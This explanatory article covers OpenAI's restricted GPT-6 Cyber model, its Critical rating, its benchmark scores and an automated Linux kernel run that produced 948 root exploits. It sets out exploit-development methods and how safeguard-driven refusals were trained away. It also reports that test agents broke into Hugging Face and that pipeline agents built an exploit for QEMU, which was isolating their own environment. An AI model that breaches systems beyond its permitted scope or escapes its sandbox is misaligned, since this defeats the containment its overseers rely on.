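# GPT-6 Cyber: OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity model and its "Critical" rating

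## What GPT-6 Cyber is and how it came about

GPT-6 Cyber is an AI model for finding security flaws in software, proving that an attacker could use them, and proposing repairs. OpenAI released it on November 5, 2026, at first only to approved customers. It is a version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose flagship model from September 2026, with further training for security research. OpenAI rated the cyber capability of both models "Critical", the higher of the two thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to rate dangerous capabilities and set the safeguards each rating requires. The previous specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, had reached only the lower threshold, "High" (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*).

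Customers can use the model through OpenAI's application programming interface (API) or in Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes a model that finds and validates exploitable flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set", meaning the systems and actions that a security team has permitted for an assignment. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, a software directory entry, lists the price as $20 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $100 per million output tokens, well above the prices of the general GPT-6 models.

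### Flaws, exploits and permission

Suppose a university has a shared computer on which every student has an ordinary account. A backup program on the machine runs with full control, because it has to copy everybody's files. Students can use it to restore an old file to any folder they name, but its programmers forgot to check whether the student has any right to that folder. The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that someone can use to make it do something its owner does not allow. One student notices and writes a short script that places a doctored file in a folder reserved for administrators, and the machine then gives the student administrator rights. The script is an *exploit*, working code that uses a vulnerability. Going from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a machine, which Linux users call "root", is *privilege escalation*. If the makers of the backup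 program don't know about the flaw, it is a *zero-day*, and installing every update won't protect the machine because no fix exists yet.

The student already had an account on the machine. An outsider would first need another flaw to get in, which is why attackers often chain several exploits together. GPT-5.6-Cyber found two flaws that could form such a chain in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. One allowed memory corruption, and the other offered a way out of the sandbox that V8 uses to contain such damage. OpenAI's researchers checked the findings and reported them to Google, which issued a fix.

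Suppose the student is honest and wants the backup program repaired. Its programmers receive many reports, a good share of them wrong, and the quickest way to convince them is to send the script, which a thief could also use. Professional testers are in the same position because they may have to break into a server to learn what an attacker could do to it, as Shao (2026) explains in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. Defensive and offensive work "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques", according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). Security people call such knowledge dual-use. A tester differs from an attacker mainly in having permission, and a model given only the text of a request has no reliable way to check for it.

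An attacker also needs only one flaw that still works, while a defender gains nothing from a discovery until somebody writes, tests and installs a patch. AI has sped up discovery far more than those later steps. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) identifies patching as the bottleneck. It cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90% of the code added in a year. A tool that finds hundreds of flaws therefore helps defenders only as far as such small teams can keep up with the patching, which is one reason OpenAI trains its cyber models to draft patches as well as exploits.

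### Why general models decline the work

A company that sells a model to the public knows little about most of its users, so it errs towards refusal, which hinders legitimate researchers. By the summer of 2026, many defenders were running into high refusal rates across all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

At OpenAI the refusals have two separate origins. Safeguards around the model screen requests related to cybersecurity and can block them. The model itself has also learned, in training, to decline some things whether or not any filter is running. OpenAI measured how much each contributes when it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber in August. It assembled a set of advanced requests, on matters such as building exploit chains, getting past a login and escalating privileges, and counted how often each model would respond. OpenAI's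 *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the results:

| Model | Share of advanced requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, with normal safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the surrounding safeguards removed, for vetted defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

The half-point difference between the first two rows is the best argument for a separate model. Removing the filters changes almost nothing for requests of this kind, because the refusals come from the model's training and it takes more training to remove them. One of OpenAI's sample requests was for a tool to bypass the password store on a Mac and decrypt a browser's cookies. Sol refused it with the safeguards on and off, as did GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was supposed to be the permissive model at the time. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

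OpenAI chose advanced and risky requests for the test, so Sol would answer far more than 1.5% of security requests in general. OpenAI recommends the general model, with its outer safeguards removed, as the starting point for most defenders, who mainly review code, analyse malware and investigate incidents. The test measures how willing the models are to respond, but it doesn't show whether the exploits in their responses would run.

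OpenAI acknowledges that a model that refuses fewer requests carries risks from misuse and from misalignment, meaning that the model acts against its operators' intentions. To address these risks, it has moved much of its checking from individual requests to the customers who make them. It verifies customers' identities and requires legal attestations before giving them access to the cyber models, and it monitors their use. Anthropic and Google have similar arrangements for vetted defenders.

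### From trusted access to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI first announced such a programme, called "trusted access", on December 10, 2025. OpenAI's models had been improving quickly at capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles solved by breaking into a practice system. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The company wrote that it was now planning as though each new model could reach High.

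OpenAI unveiled GPT-5.4-Cyber, the first of its cyber models, on April 14, 2026. A week earlier, Anthropic had announced its Mythos model, which it was letting only select organisations use, for defence, under Project Glasswing. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after rival announces AI model* (2026) describes OpenAI's model as a variant of its flagship at the time, tuned for defensive work and limited at first to a few organisations because it was more permissive.

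In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, the programme through which it still supplies its security tools and cyber models. Customers at one access level used the general model GPT-5.5 for verified defensive work. The most permissive level offered a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for jobs such as penetration testing (breaking into clients' systems with their consent), according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos*. OpenAI had begun rolling out that preview two weeks after GPT-5.5, as it wrote in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*.

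The preview refused fewer requests than GPT-5.5, which was its main purpose. The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, released on June 22, was the first that OpenAI claimed was also more capable. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The gap was much wider on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%. Some of the improvement could still come from fewer refusals, since refused tasks score zero, and OpenAI didn't publish a breakdown.

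On August 7, OpenAI announced that its next general model, Astra, might be Critical. Axios reported that the release was delayed after Astra reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing. On August 10, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber and divided Daybreak into two tiers: Daybreak Blue, for defensive work with general models, and the stricter Daybreak Red, for exploit development and the cyber models. At the time, OpenAI was still investigating how AI agents in its test environments had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It wrote that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved in the break-in.

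For all its willingness, GPT-5.6-Cyber was not clearly more skilled than the general model underneath it. It beat Sol on ExploitGym and at finding zero-days and judging their severity. In a test that also graded the written vulnerability report it did worse, which OpenAI put down to shorter and less detailed reports. On ExploitBench, a harder exploit-writing test that leaves more of the target's defences switched on, Sol came out ahead under the standard limit of 300 turns, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit. OpenAI rated both models High. In real software the cyber model nonetheless turned up a good deal, including more than 400 privilege-escalation flaws in an operating system kernel that OpenAI left unnamed. (The kernel is the core of an operating system, the part that controls access to everything else on the machine.)

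GPT-6 Astra followed on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap". It went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to come later, according to The National (2026). Astra, a general-purpose model, was the first of these models to be rated Critical, two months before any specialised model. OpenAI therefore already considered Astra Critical when it built a cyber model on it.

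Forlini (2026), *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model*, broke the news of that next model on September 24, along with plans for a security product to help customers deploy it. Shao reports that OpenAI sees security as an important way to win more business customers and has hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry. The research firm Gartner expected worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity to reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the 2025 figure.

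On November 4, the day before the launch, OpenAI published a demonstration titled *A thousand fewer paths to root*. It describes an automated system that validated 948 privilege-escalation vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and generated patches for them in a single run, which cost $1.2 million in model usage. OpenAI refers to the model only as "our cyber model". Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, therefore described it as unreleased, while Shao identifies it as GPT-6 Cyber.

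OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5. It was the company's fourth cyber model of the year, after those of April, June and August. Riley reports that OpenAI said it would extend access to all Daybreak Red customers "over the coming weeks" and was opening GPT-5.6-Cyber to them in the meantime. It is unclear whether the wider release had happened by early December 2026.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports the safety tests of the newer general models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, is dated November 17, twelve days after the launch of GPT-6 Cyber. It also includes evaluations for the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. No cyber-specific version of GPT-6.2 was publicly known by early December. The preview of the older GPT-5.5-Cyber is due to retire on February 1, 2027, according to TrustList.

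## What OpenAI's own tests measured

OpenAI ran GPT-6 Cyber on seven cyber benchmarks, each a fixed set of tasks with a rule for counting success. In four of them, the model starts from a known flaw and has to write an exploit for it. The other three cover earlier stages, when a researcher is still looking for flaws or trying to understand a program without its source code.

### Writing exploits for known flaws

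OpenAI's headline figure comes from ExploitGym. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) reports that the University of California, Berkeley directed the project, with several AI companies, including OpenAI, collaborating. OpenAI runs the tasks in its own software. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) is therefore only partly right to call ExploitGym an OpenAI evaluation.

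*ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in popular software. In each task, the model receives a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that triggers the flaw, and must turn it into a working exploit. With the university's backup program, the proof might be a restore request that drops a harmless file into a forbidden folder. The exploit would have to let the student run commands as an administrator. The paper's criterion is "unauthorized code execution," which means that the attacker's code runs with rights the software's security design should have denied it.

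Modern software has defences that make this last step difficult, and OpenAI also ran a hardened version of ExploitGym with three of them switched on. One is address space layout randomisation, which shuffles the locations of code and data in memory so that an exploit can't rely on fixed addresses. Another is the stack canary, a secret value placed beside sensitive data. If an attack overwrites the canary, the program detects the change and stops. The third is the V8 sandbox, which GPT-5.6-Cyber had found a way to escape in August.

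ExploitBench covers only Chrome's V8 engine. According to OpenAI, the model has to develop a V8 flaw into a full exploit, with less information about the flaw than it gets in ExploitGym. By September the original version was no longer useful for telling strong models apart. Noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. OpenAI's internal port uses recently disclosed flaws in V8 and Chrome, and Astra scored only 39.0% on those from June to August 2026. The older flaws may have been easier, or Astra may have seen discussions of them in its training data. The scores don't show which, but the lower one is the better guide to how Astra would do with a newly disclosed browser flaw.

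In RemoteExploitBench, a new test, OpenAI installs applications with known vulnerabilities in a controlled environment, and the model has to break into them over the network. The applications include GitLab, which stores companies' source code; the database PostgreSQL; and Jenkins, which automates building software. This test is the closest of the seven to an ordinary break-in at a company that hasn't kept its software up to date.

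### Finding flaws and taking programs apart

SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering. The model receives a program without its source code and has to figure out how it works. Each task has six goals and counts as solved only if the model reaches all of them.

The web penetration test also withholds the source code, so the model has to look for vulnerabilities in a web application as an outsider would. OpenAI scores the model by recall, the share of the application's vulnerabilities that it finds. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a model that reported 40 real flaws and 400 imaginary ones would score the same as one that reported only the 40 real ones. The second report would be much more useful to a security team.

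SEC-Bench Pro tests long searches for vulnerabilities in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. The model must also demonstrate the flaw with a proof of concept, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster*.

### The scores

OpenAI spread its results over the charts in its launch post and the system card, the document in which it reports the model's safety tests and safeguards. Park (2026), in *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시*, a post on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, brought them together:

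| Test | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Astra, standard safeguards | Astra, reduced refusals | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 32.1% | 0.0% | 42.4% | 48.5% |
| ExploitGym, hardened | – | – | 29.7% | 36.9% |
| RemoteExploitBench | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.7% |
| ExploitBench, OpenAI's port | – | 0.0% | 39.0% | 42.0% |
| SRE-Bench | – | 62.5% | 88.0% | 92.8% |
| Web penetration test (recall) | – | 0.0% | 32.0% | 40.3% |
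| SEC-Bench Pro | – | – | 85.4% | 87.0% |

OpenAI's charts label Astra with reduced refusals "Daybreak Blue", but customers in the Blue tier ordinarily get Astra with its standard safeguards. Park found in OpenAI's technical documentation that the reduced-refusal setting requires approval for Daybreak Red. The system card gives figures for "GPT-6 Astra" on the hardened ExploitGym and SEC-Bench Pro without naming the setting. Park reasonably inferred that they belong in the reduced-refusals column, because the card's numbers for ExploitGym and SRE-Bench match the reduced-refusal bars in the charts.

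The same model scores 42.4% on ExploitGym when it refuses less, so the zeros under standard safeguards can't reflect a lack of skill. For anyone without special approval, refusals and filters affect scores more than any other difference in the table, except on SRE-Bench. Astra still solves 62.5% of SRE-Bench tasks with the standard safeguards on, perhaps because working out what a program does is a more ordinary request than attacking it.

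### Where the 51% comes from

OpenAI advertises a 51% relative improvement on ExploitGym, from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber to 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, a rise of 16.4 percentage points. The two cyber models were built on different general models, so the figure combines the benefit of a better base model with the benefit of security training.

Comparing GPT-6 Cyber with the model it was built from, Astra with reduced refusals, isolates the effect of its extra security training. Without that training, Astra scores 42.4%, which is 10.3 points above GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber scores another 6.1 points higher, a relative improvement of 14% over Astra and 51% over GPT-5.6-Cyber. On a set of 898 tasks, 6.1 points would be about 55 extra exploits.

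Even this split slightly understates the new base model's contribution, because it compares a general model with an older specialised one. noze lists 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model underneath GPT-5.6-Cyber. Astra scores 12.1 points higher than Sol. Security training added 1.8 points to Sol and 6.1 to Astra, a difference of 4.3 points. The better base model therefore accounts for 12.1 points of the full 16.4-point gain, or roughly three-quarters, and the larger effect of the newer security training accounts for the other 4.3.

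noze's figures allow the same calculation for three other tests, this time over the whole distance from Sol to GPT-6 Cyber:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Points gained from Sol to Astra | Points added by GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 12.1 | 6.1 |
| ExploitBench, OpenAI's port | 11.5% | 27.5 | 3.0 |
| SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 32.1 | 4.8 |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 79.1% | 6.3 | 1.6 |

On every test, the gain between general models is the larger of the two, and on the browser exploits it is nine times as large. Astra is the main reason OpenAI's cyber models improved so much in the autumn of 2026.

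Apart from RemoteExploitBench, where Astra refused every task, the security training raised scores most on two tests that are not in this second table. It added 7.3 points on the hardened ExploitGym and 8.3 on the web penetration test, both relative gains of about a quarter. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型* (2026) gives the same scores for both models on the web penetration test. The hardened result deserves more attention than the headline one because software in real use normally has these defences switched on. The defences lower GPT-6 Cyber's score by about 12 points and Astra's by about 13, so GPT-6 Cyber keeps three-quarters of its ordinary ExploitGym score and Astra keeps 70%.

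Some of the 6.1-point difference on ExploitGym could come from willingness instead of skill, if Astra with reduced refusals still declines a few of the tasks. But if Astra were as skilled as GPT-6 Cyber and solved 48.5% of the tasks it attempted, it would have to refuse about one task in eight to score 42.4% overall, which is what it would take to explain the whole difference.

These figures are not comparable with ExploitGym scores from before August. In June, OpenAI reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is higher than the 32.1% for its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. But in August, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed GPT-5.5-Cyber on the benchmark, and noted in a footnote that it had moved all its ExploitGym runs to a new internal implementation in isolated, more secure environments. If the 32.1% comes from that implementation, GPT-5.5-Cyber must have scored lower than that there,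 a drop of more than seven points for an unchanged model. The new test set-up would then have changed the score by more than GPT-6 Cyber's security training did.

### Nineteen tasks

RemoteExploitBench has by far the widest gap in the table because Astra with reduced refusals declined every task, so the gap doesn't reflect a difference in skill. GPT-6 Cyber completed 94.7% of the tasks, which the launch post rounds to 95%. Park reports that the model's only failure was an exploit it couldn't get to work remotely.

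Those two facts imply that the benchmark has about 19 tasks, since one failure makes up 5.3% of them. A score of 18 out of 19 is 94.7%, whereas 17 out of 18 would be 94.4% and 19 out of 20 would be 95.0%.

Each of the 19 tasks is therefore worth more than five percentage points, and a second failure would have lowered the score to 89.5%. With 18 successes in 19 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 74% to just under 100%. The result is still impressive, because even a 74% success rate would mean that the model breaks into most servers of this kind when they have a known, unpatched flaw. But the result doesn't show whether security training made GPT-6 Cyber better at such attacks, because Astra never attempted one.

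The result explains why OpenAI sells a separate model. In August, removing the outer safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol barely changed how many advanced requests it answered. Astra's reduced-refusal setting does considerably more, enough that Astra attempts exploits in ExploitGym and probes web applications. But the setting makes no difference to attacks on remote servers, which penetration testers need when a client hires them to attack its servers.

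### Is it better than Astra when Astra cooperates?

OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. RemoteExploitBench doesn't test this claim because Astra refused throughout. GPT-6 Cyber led by 1.6 to 8.3 points on all six of the other tests OpenAI ran, so the claim holds for those tests.

The 6.1-point lead on ExploitGym is unlikely to be luck, because the benchmark has 898 tasks. The lead on SEC-Bench Pro is only 1.6 points. If the two models had worked on separate random sets of tasks, each would have needed to try around 3,400 to make chance an unlikely explanation for a gap that small. Fewer are needed when both models attempt the same tasks, but the result is still best treated as a tie.

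Some of the other leads also look smaller when the models get repeated attempts. On SRE-Bench, according to noze, Astra's score rises from 88.0% with a single attempt to 99.2% when it gets four, so GPT-6 Cyber's 92.8% mostly means that it solves tasks on the first try more often. That has some value, especially in reverse engineering, where nobody may know the right answer in advance. But GPT-6 Cyber costs twice as much per token, so a team could give Astra a second try for the same money if both models used the same number of tokens. Extra tries are easy to use with exploits, because a team can run each one to see whether it works.

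The tests may also favour GPT-6 Cyber because OpenAI designed or adapted most of them. When it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI wrote that the model had improved on some specialised tasks "that we directly trained for". If the same is true of GPT-6 Cyber, its lead would shrink on less familiar work. There is a hint of this in FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that the security company Irregular runs on real, off-the-shelf products. Astra solved slightly more of them than GPT-6 Cyber did. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says the challenges have no planted vulnerability and no predefined route to the goal.

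Overall, GPT-6 Cyber looks modestly better than Astra at writing exploits and testing web applications, and about as good at finding flaws in browser engines, when Astra doesn't refuse the task. The difference may not justify the price for customers whose work Astra will do, but customers whose job is to attack remote servers can't use Astra instead.

### What the tests leave out

In ExploitGym, the model starts with an input that triggers a known flaw. In the web test, it has to find the flaw itself, but it has only one application to search. A real intruder usually has to learn what machines are on an unfamiliar network, decide which ones matter, and move between them, often using stolen passwords and careless settings instead of exploits. A defender who notices the intrusion can also disconnect a machine or change the passwords, which may undo a week of the attacker's work. None of the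 seven tests includes a defender or gives a better score for avoiding detection.

It would be natural to assume that the scores therefore exaggerate what the models could do to a real organisation. In one respect they may do the opposite. Astra is 12 points better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which sounds like steady progress. Yet when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set both models loose on a simulated company network with their cyber safeguards disabled, Sol never succeeded and Astra did so in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An attack on a network is a long sequence of steps, and a model that fails a little less often at each step can go from never finishing to nearly always finishing. (That network had no active defenders either.)

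A benchmark score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, splits up its work and checks its output. Bot Mutiny reports that in OpenAI's Linux research, which used a large harness of the company's own, GPT-6 Cyber produced 948 working exploits and Sol produced 166. GPT-6 Cyber's total is more than five times Sol's, while the two models' ExploitGym scores differ by a factor of 1.6.

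None of the seven tests grades a patch, although OpenAI itself says patching is the bottleneck for defenders. Nor do they grade the written report that a maintainer has to read before fixing anything, which is where GPT-5.6-Cyber had fallen behind Sol in August. The closest published result is from ExpertSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks unrelated to security. Astra scored 83.2% on it and GPT-6 Cyber 83.0%. The security training evidently didn't harm the model's general programming, but the scores don't show that it made the model any better at patching.

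## The Linux kernel run and its 948 working exploits

OpenAI's benchmarks test separate parts of a security researcher's job, but in October 2026 the company tried the whole job on real software. An automated system read the Linux kernel's source code, reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities, turned 948 of them into exploits that give an ordinary user root access, and drafted patches. The run was part of Patch the Planet, OpenAI's initiative for finding and fixing flaws in open-source software, according to OpenNET's detailed Russian account, *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026).

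### Why the kernel

Linux runs most of the world's cloud servers and, inside Android, most of its phones. A flaw in its kernel, the core of the operating system, can endanger any Linux machine that has the affected part of the kernel switched on, whereas the flaw in the university's backup program endangered only machines that ran that program.

Someone with root on a Linux machine can read and change every user's files, install programs and erase the logs of the break-in. On cloud servers, hosting companies often run different customers' software in containers, which keep programs apart but share a single kernel, so an attacker who takes over the kernel from inside one container may be able to reach the others.

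All 948 exploits are local, so an attacker first needs an ordinary user's access to the machine, as the student had. An outsider might gain that access by stealing a password or breaking into a web application.

The kernel also suits this kind of experiment because its source code is public, anyone can run a copy in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one), and it is easy to check whether a program has root at the end. People and automated tools have searched the code for flaws for decades, so any flaw a new system finds has already escaped a lot of attention.

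### From source code to patch

OpenAI calls its system an autonomous pipeline and divides it into discovery, validation, exploitability assessment and patch generation. Two kinds of agents, each a copy of a model with its own assignment and tools, handle discovery. Scout agents decide where to look, and analyst agents examine those places.

The scouts start with the whole kernel, about 40 million lines of code, which would be expensive to study closely. They examine the code without running it and pick out the parts most likely to contain vulnerabilities. OpenNET reports that this left 2.8 million lines in this run, or 7% of the kernel. The risk at this stage is that the scouts will skip a file with a serious flaw, which no later stage would find. The 1,724 vulnerabilities are therefore a minimum for the whole kernel.

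The analysts search the selected code for specific mistakes. They produce candidates, which are claims that some piece of code can do something it shouldn't. These claims are often wrong for mundane reasons. For example, an analyst might notice that a function never checks the size of its input but miss that every caller checks the size first. Similarly, the backup program's missing check would have been harmless if another part of the machine had blocked writes to the administrators' folder.

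Validation removes most errors of this sort. Agents write a prototype exploit for each candidate and run it in an isolated virtual machine, where a crash does no harm. If the exploit doesn't trigger the flaw, the candidate is discarded. This test is much stricter than asking a second model whether the first one's argument sounds right, and it gives the maintainers (the developers responsible for each part of the kernel) an exploit they can run themselves. It also discards some real flaws, since an agent may fail to trigger one that a more patient attacker could.

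A crash can have a different cause from the one an agent suspects, though. In one case from the run, an agent was trying to exploit a suspected flaw in the code that handles system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. Its attempts kept ending in a crash. The agent traced the fault to QEMU, the software that simulated the machine, and reported the flaw there. At the next stage, another agent wrote an exploit for it.

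That was a good diagnosis, and a less careful system might have counted the crash as a kernel vulnerability. The result is also uncomfortable, because QEMU was what isolated the test environment. The agents had been set to attack a kernel inside a virtual machine and ended up with an exploit for QEMU itself. OpenNET doesn't report that any agent used it to escape. Still, anyone who runs such a pipeline would be unwise to rely on the virtual machine alone for containment.

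The exploitability assessment starts from the reproduced flaws and their prototypes. A prototype may do no more than crash the kernel, which is a nuisance on a shared machine but doesn't give anyone control of it. Agents now try to develop it into an exploit that gains root on an ordinary Linux distribution with the usual defences on. The tests used four of them:

- Supervisor mode execution prevention stops the kernel from running code that sits in an ordinary program's memory.
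- Supervisor mode access prevention stops the kernel from reading or writing a program's memory except when it explicitly means to.
- Kernel address space layout randomisation is the kernel's version of the address shuffling in the hardened ExploitGym.
- Hardened usercopy checks the boundaries when the kernel copies data to or from a program.

Some flaws don't give root access but let a program read kernel memory. The pipeline counts exploits for these separately, as information leaks. A leak can expose secrets directly. It can also reveal the kernel's randomised location in memory, which makes a second flaw easier to exploit.

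The agents' failure to get root or a leak from a flaw at this stage is weak evidence that the flaw is harmless, because other agents, or the same agents with more effort, might succeed.

The agents write the patch last, when they already have a description of the flaw and code that triggers it. The exploit doubles as a test, because it should stop working once the patch is in place. A good patch must pass this test, but a patch that passes may still block only one route to the flaw, slow down a part of the kernel that has to be fast, or break a program that relied on the old behaviour. According to OpenNET, a person checked every exploit and every patch at the end, so the pipeline was autonomous only up to that point.

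### What came out

The counts from the run fit together as follows.

| Result | Number | Share of reproduced flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reproduced | 1,724 | 100% |
| Exploits that gained root | 948 | 55% |
| Exploits that leaked information | 219 or 291 | 13% or 17% |
| Root exploits that also worked in Google's kernelCTF environment | 21 | 1.2% |
| Leak exploits that also worked there | 25 | 1.5% |

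OpenNET's Russian article gives a figure of 291 for leaks, while *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře*, a short Czech report by Fikar, gives 219. One is probably a slip, since both numbers contain the same three digits. A reader's comment under the OpenNET article quotes a total of 1,169 working exploits, which would leave 221 for leaks and so supports the lower figure.

If no flaw gave both root access and a leak, between 485 and 557 of the reproduced vulnerabilities gave neither. Maintainers still have reason to fix them, because a flaw that crashes the kernel can take a server offline, and a better model may be able to exploit it further next year.

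The 55% is an imperfect measure of GPT-6 Cyber's skill because the pipeline's agents chose the kernel flaws themselves. They looked in places where an attack seemed promising and kept only the flaws they could reproduce. On ExploitGym, which supplied the flaws, the model wrote exploits for 48.5% of them. The higher rate on the real kernel therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it was easier than the benchmark.

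Only 21 of OpenAI's root exploits worked in kernelCTF, a contest in which Google invites researchers to break into a specially protected Linux system. The contest's environment leaves out much of the code that an attacker could otherwise reach. If OpenAI tried all 948 exploits there, 2.2% worked. Administrators can evidently remove most of these routes to root by switching off unused parts of the kernel, without waiting for patches.

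Twenty-one is still a large number for that contest, where participants demonstrated 26 root exploits in all of 2026, according to OpenNET. One automated run, aimed at the kernel in general, produced about four-fifths as many.

The agents also developed at least ten previously unknown exploitation techniques. A technique is a general method for using a flaw to gain control or for bypassing a defence, and it can still work with other flaws after the first is patched. Stopping it usually requires changing the kernel's defences, so these techniques may matter for longer than most of the 948 exploits.

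### Six times the earlier model

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI compared GPT-6 Cyber with GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited 166 vulnerabilities in the same harness. GPT-6 Cyber's total of 948 is 5.7 times as high. Sol's result dates from July, as Fikar points out, and kernel developers kept fixing flaws in the three months before GPT-6 Cyber's October run. The newer model therefore had somewhat fewer flaws to find, which makes the ratio more impressive.

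Other differences may have the opposite effect. Sol is a general model, and in OpenAI's August test it answered only about 2% of advanced security requests even without its outer safeguards. Unless OpenAI ran a version of Sol that refused less, Sol refused to write some of the exploits it failed to produce. Systems that share a harness may also use different amounts of compute, and one that uses more for searching will tend to find more.

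Better exploit writing can't account for the whole ratio. On ExploitGym, where both models start from a known flaw, GPT-6 Cyber's score is 1.6 times Sol's. If its advantage was about the same on the kernel, GPT-6 Cyber must also have reproduced around 3.6 times as many flaws to write exploits for. This rough estimate suggests that most of the improvement came in the earlier stages, where the agents read code and test suspected flaws. OpenAI similarly gives "Stronger models find more vulnerabilities" as one of its own findings.

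Press accounts disagree about which model produced these results. Fikar names GPT-5.6 Cyber, and OpenNET names both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Cyber, as Bot Mutiny relays it, credits that model with both the 1,724 and the 948. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) also names GPT-6 Cyber, but says the model "helped an automated system" get these results. OpenAI's own attribution is the one to follow. The other names may come from a chart of earlier models, or older models may have handled part of the pipeline.

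### What $1,279 covers

OpenAI put the API cost of the run at $1.2 million. OpenNET gives a total of $1.21 million and a cost per root exploit of $1,279, which Kovacs rounds to $1,280.

The $1,279 average cost per exploit includes reading 2.8 million lines of code, testing candidates that failed validation, and working on the 776 reproduced flaws that never led to root. Averaged over all the reproduced flaws, the cost is about $700 each. If OpenAI used the prices it now charges for GPT-6 Cyber, $1,279 would buy nearly 13 million output tokens.

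The hacking contests Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN pay between $20,000 and $70,000 for an exploit of this kind, which is 16 to 55 times as much as the $1,279. This gap slightly overstates the model's cost advantage, because the $1,279 covers only model usage. A prize has to attract a skilled person who could sell the exploit elsewhere, and it rewards months of work that may come to nothing.

The cost figure excludes the work of the people who designed and debugged the pipeline and checked the results. If checking an exploit and its patch takes two hours, checking all 948 would take 1,896 hours, about a year's work for one person. At $100 an hour, that would add $200 to the cost of each flaw. A maintainer then has to understand the flaw, review the patch and test it, which OpenAI doesn't pay for.

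The price also depends heavily on the target. Dividing the full $1.21 million by the 21 root exploits that worked in the kernelCTF environment gives almost $58,000 each, well within the range of the contest prizes. That overstates what a dedicated search would cost, because the run wasn't aimed at kernelCTF and produced hundreds of other exploits for the same money. The figure of $1,279 for root applies to ordinary Linux installations, and an attacker who will accept any ordinary server needs only one of the 948 exploits. An attacker who needs to get into a particular well-protected system should expect to pay more.

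### How many were new

Kovacs describes the 948 flaws as unique, meaning that none was counted more than once under different exploits. Such double counting is a real risk when many agents search the same code. Some of the flaws may still have been known already.

"A third of the flaws were being publicly discussed", according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. If that means a third of the 948, about 316 were under discussion and 632 were not; if it means a third of the 1,724, the figures are about 575 and 1,149. Either way, 948 is too high as a count of zero-days, because kernel developers read the public mailing lists and already know about flaws discussed there, even those that haven't been fixed.

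The flaws that had already been discussed are just as dangerous as the others, because anyone can read the same messages. Maintainers can use a working exploit to see which of the hundreds of open discussions concern a way to gain root access. But these flaws are weaker evidence of discovery. The agents may have found them independently, or a model may have come across a discussion, and the total alone doesn't separate the two cases.

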